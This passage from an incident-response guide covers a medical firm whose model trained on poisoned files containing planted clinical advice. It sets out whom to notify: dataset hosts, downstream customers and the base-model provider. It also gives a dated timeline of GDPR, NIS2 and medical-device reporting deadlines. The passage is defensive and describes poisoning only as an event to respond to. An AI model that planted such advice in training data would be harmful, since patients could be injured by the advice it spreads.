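The firm should decide in advance who approves a notice. In CoSAI's sample table of roles, the legal team is accountable for external communications and the communications team carries them out. A medical firm should also have a clinician read every notice, because a lawyer may not realise that "consider reviewing affected outputs" is too vague for a busy doctor. CoSAI recommends preparing approved templates before an incident, which should save several hours when the firm has a 24-hour deadline.

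### Dataset hosts and people who built on the model

If the planted material came from a public dataset, the firm should tell the host which files are affected, their hashes, and which version the firm downloaded and on what date. The host can then remove the files, look for other uploads from the same account, and warn people who have already downloaded the files, since removing them from the website would not change existing copies.

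The host may reasonably want evidence before accusing a contributor, so the firm should include a short explanation and, if it can do so safely, an example. It should remove patients' details first.

People who built on the firm's model need different information. A customer who has only the weights may not be able to use the original documents, but can compare its model's hash with a list of affected checkpoints. In the notice, the firm should also ask whether customers have trained smaller models on the affected model's answers. Each customer then has to warn anyone who built on its own version.

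If the firm discovers that the base model it started from was poisoned, it should inform the model's developer and, if another company distributed the weights, the distributor. In the EU, a company that builds on a general-purpose model can also complain to the European Commission if it believes the model's provider has broken its duties under Articles 53 to 55. The Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* page lists cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents among those duties. Poisoning alone does not prove a violation, but a complaint would be stronger if the provider had not answered the firm's warning.

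### Which facts start the firm's clocks

Assume the firm has 80 employees in the EU, controls the patient data in its corpus, and sells a product that counts as a medical device. Some of the 260 changed files contain details that could identify patients. The firm switches its clinics to Release 6 on 14 November, the fourth day.

| Date | New fact | Duty it may start | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
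| 11 November (day 1) | A key that could read and write patient data was public | GDPR, once investigation makes a breach reasonably certain | None yet |
| 13 November (day 3) | 260 files changed, some of them about identifiable patients | GDPR notification | 16 November |
| 13 November (day 3) | The changes could cause considerable damage if a model learns from them | NIS2 early warning and notification | 14 and 16 November |
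| 14 November (day 4) | The firm replaces Release 7 to protect patients | Medical-device report of a corrective action, and a notice to clinics | Before the switch, or without delay if it is urgent |
| 20 November (day 10) | Release 7 trained on planted advice that might injure patients | Medical-device report of a possible serious incident | 5 December; 22 November if it is a serious public health threat |

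The duty to report is hardest to judge on the first day, because an exposed key does not prove that anyone accessed personal data. The firm cannot postpone the GDPR deadline by declining to check its logs, since data protection authorities expect a prompt investigation. If the firm learns from its logs on 12 November that a stranger downloaded patient letters, the 72 hours start then, and the firm reports the later discovery of altered files as an update to its first notification.

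On 13 November the firm doesn't know who changed the files. This need not delay the GDPR report, because the law also covers accidental alteration if a breach of security caused it. The firm can explain that it is still looking for the cause. It must also consider the risk to other patients who might receive bad advice, since the GDPR refers to risks to people in general, not only to those whose letters changed.

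The NIS2 deadlines are more open to argument. The firm could say the incident became significant only on 20 November, when reviewers found the planted advice and the engineer confirmed that a model in use had trained on it. The early warning would then be due on 21 November and the notification on 23 November. But a firm that withdraws a product on 14 November to protect patients will struggle to argue that it saw no danger of considerable damage that week. Sending the early warning on the 14th is safer, and the firm can correct it later. The final report would be due a month after the notification.

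13 November is a Friday, so both short deadlines that start that day include a weekend. The firm needs someone authorized to file a report on a Saturday, and a list of the correct authorities in every country where its clinics operate.

The Cyber Resilience Act would not apply to this medical device. If the firm sold ordinary office software instead, it would probably have to report under the Act within 24 hours of the discovery on 20 November, provided the planted behaviour could weaken the product's security. Article 73 of the AI Act would not require a report in December 2026 in either case. If a patient died because a doctor followed the planted advice, medical-device law would require the firm to report the death no later than ten days after learning of it, even if the firm had already reported the corrective action.
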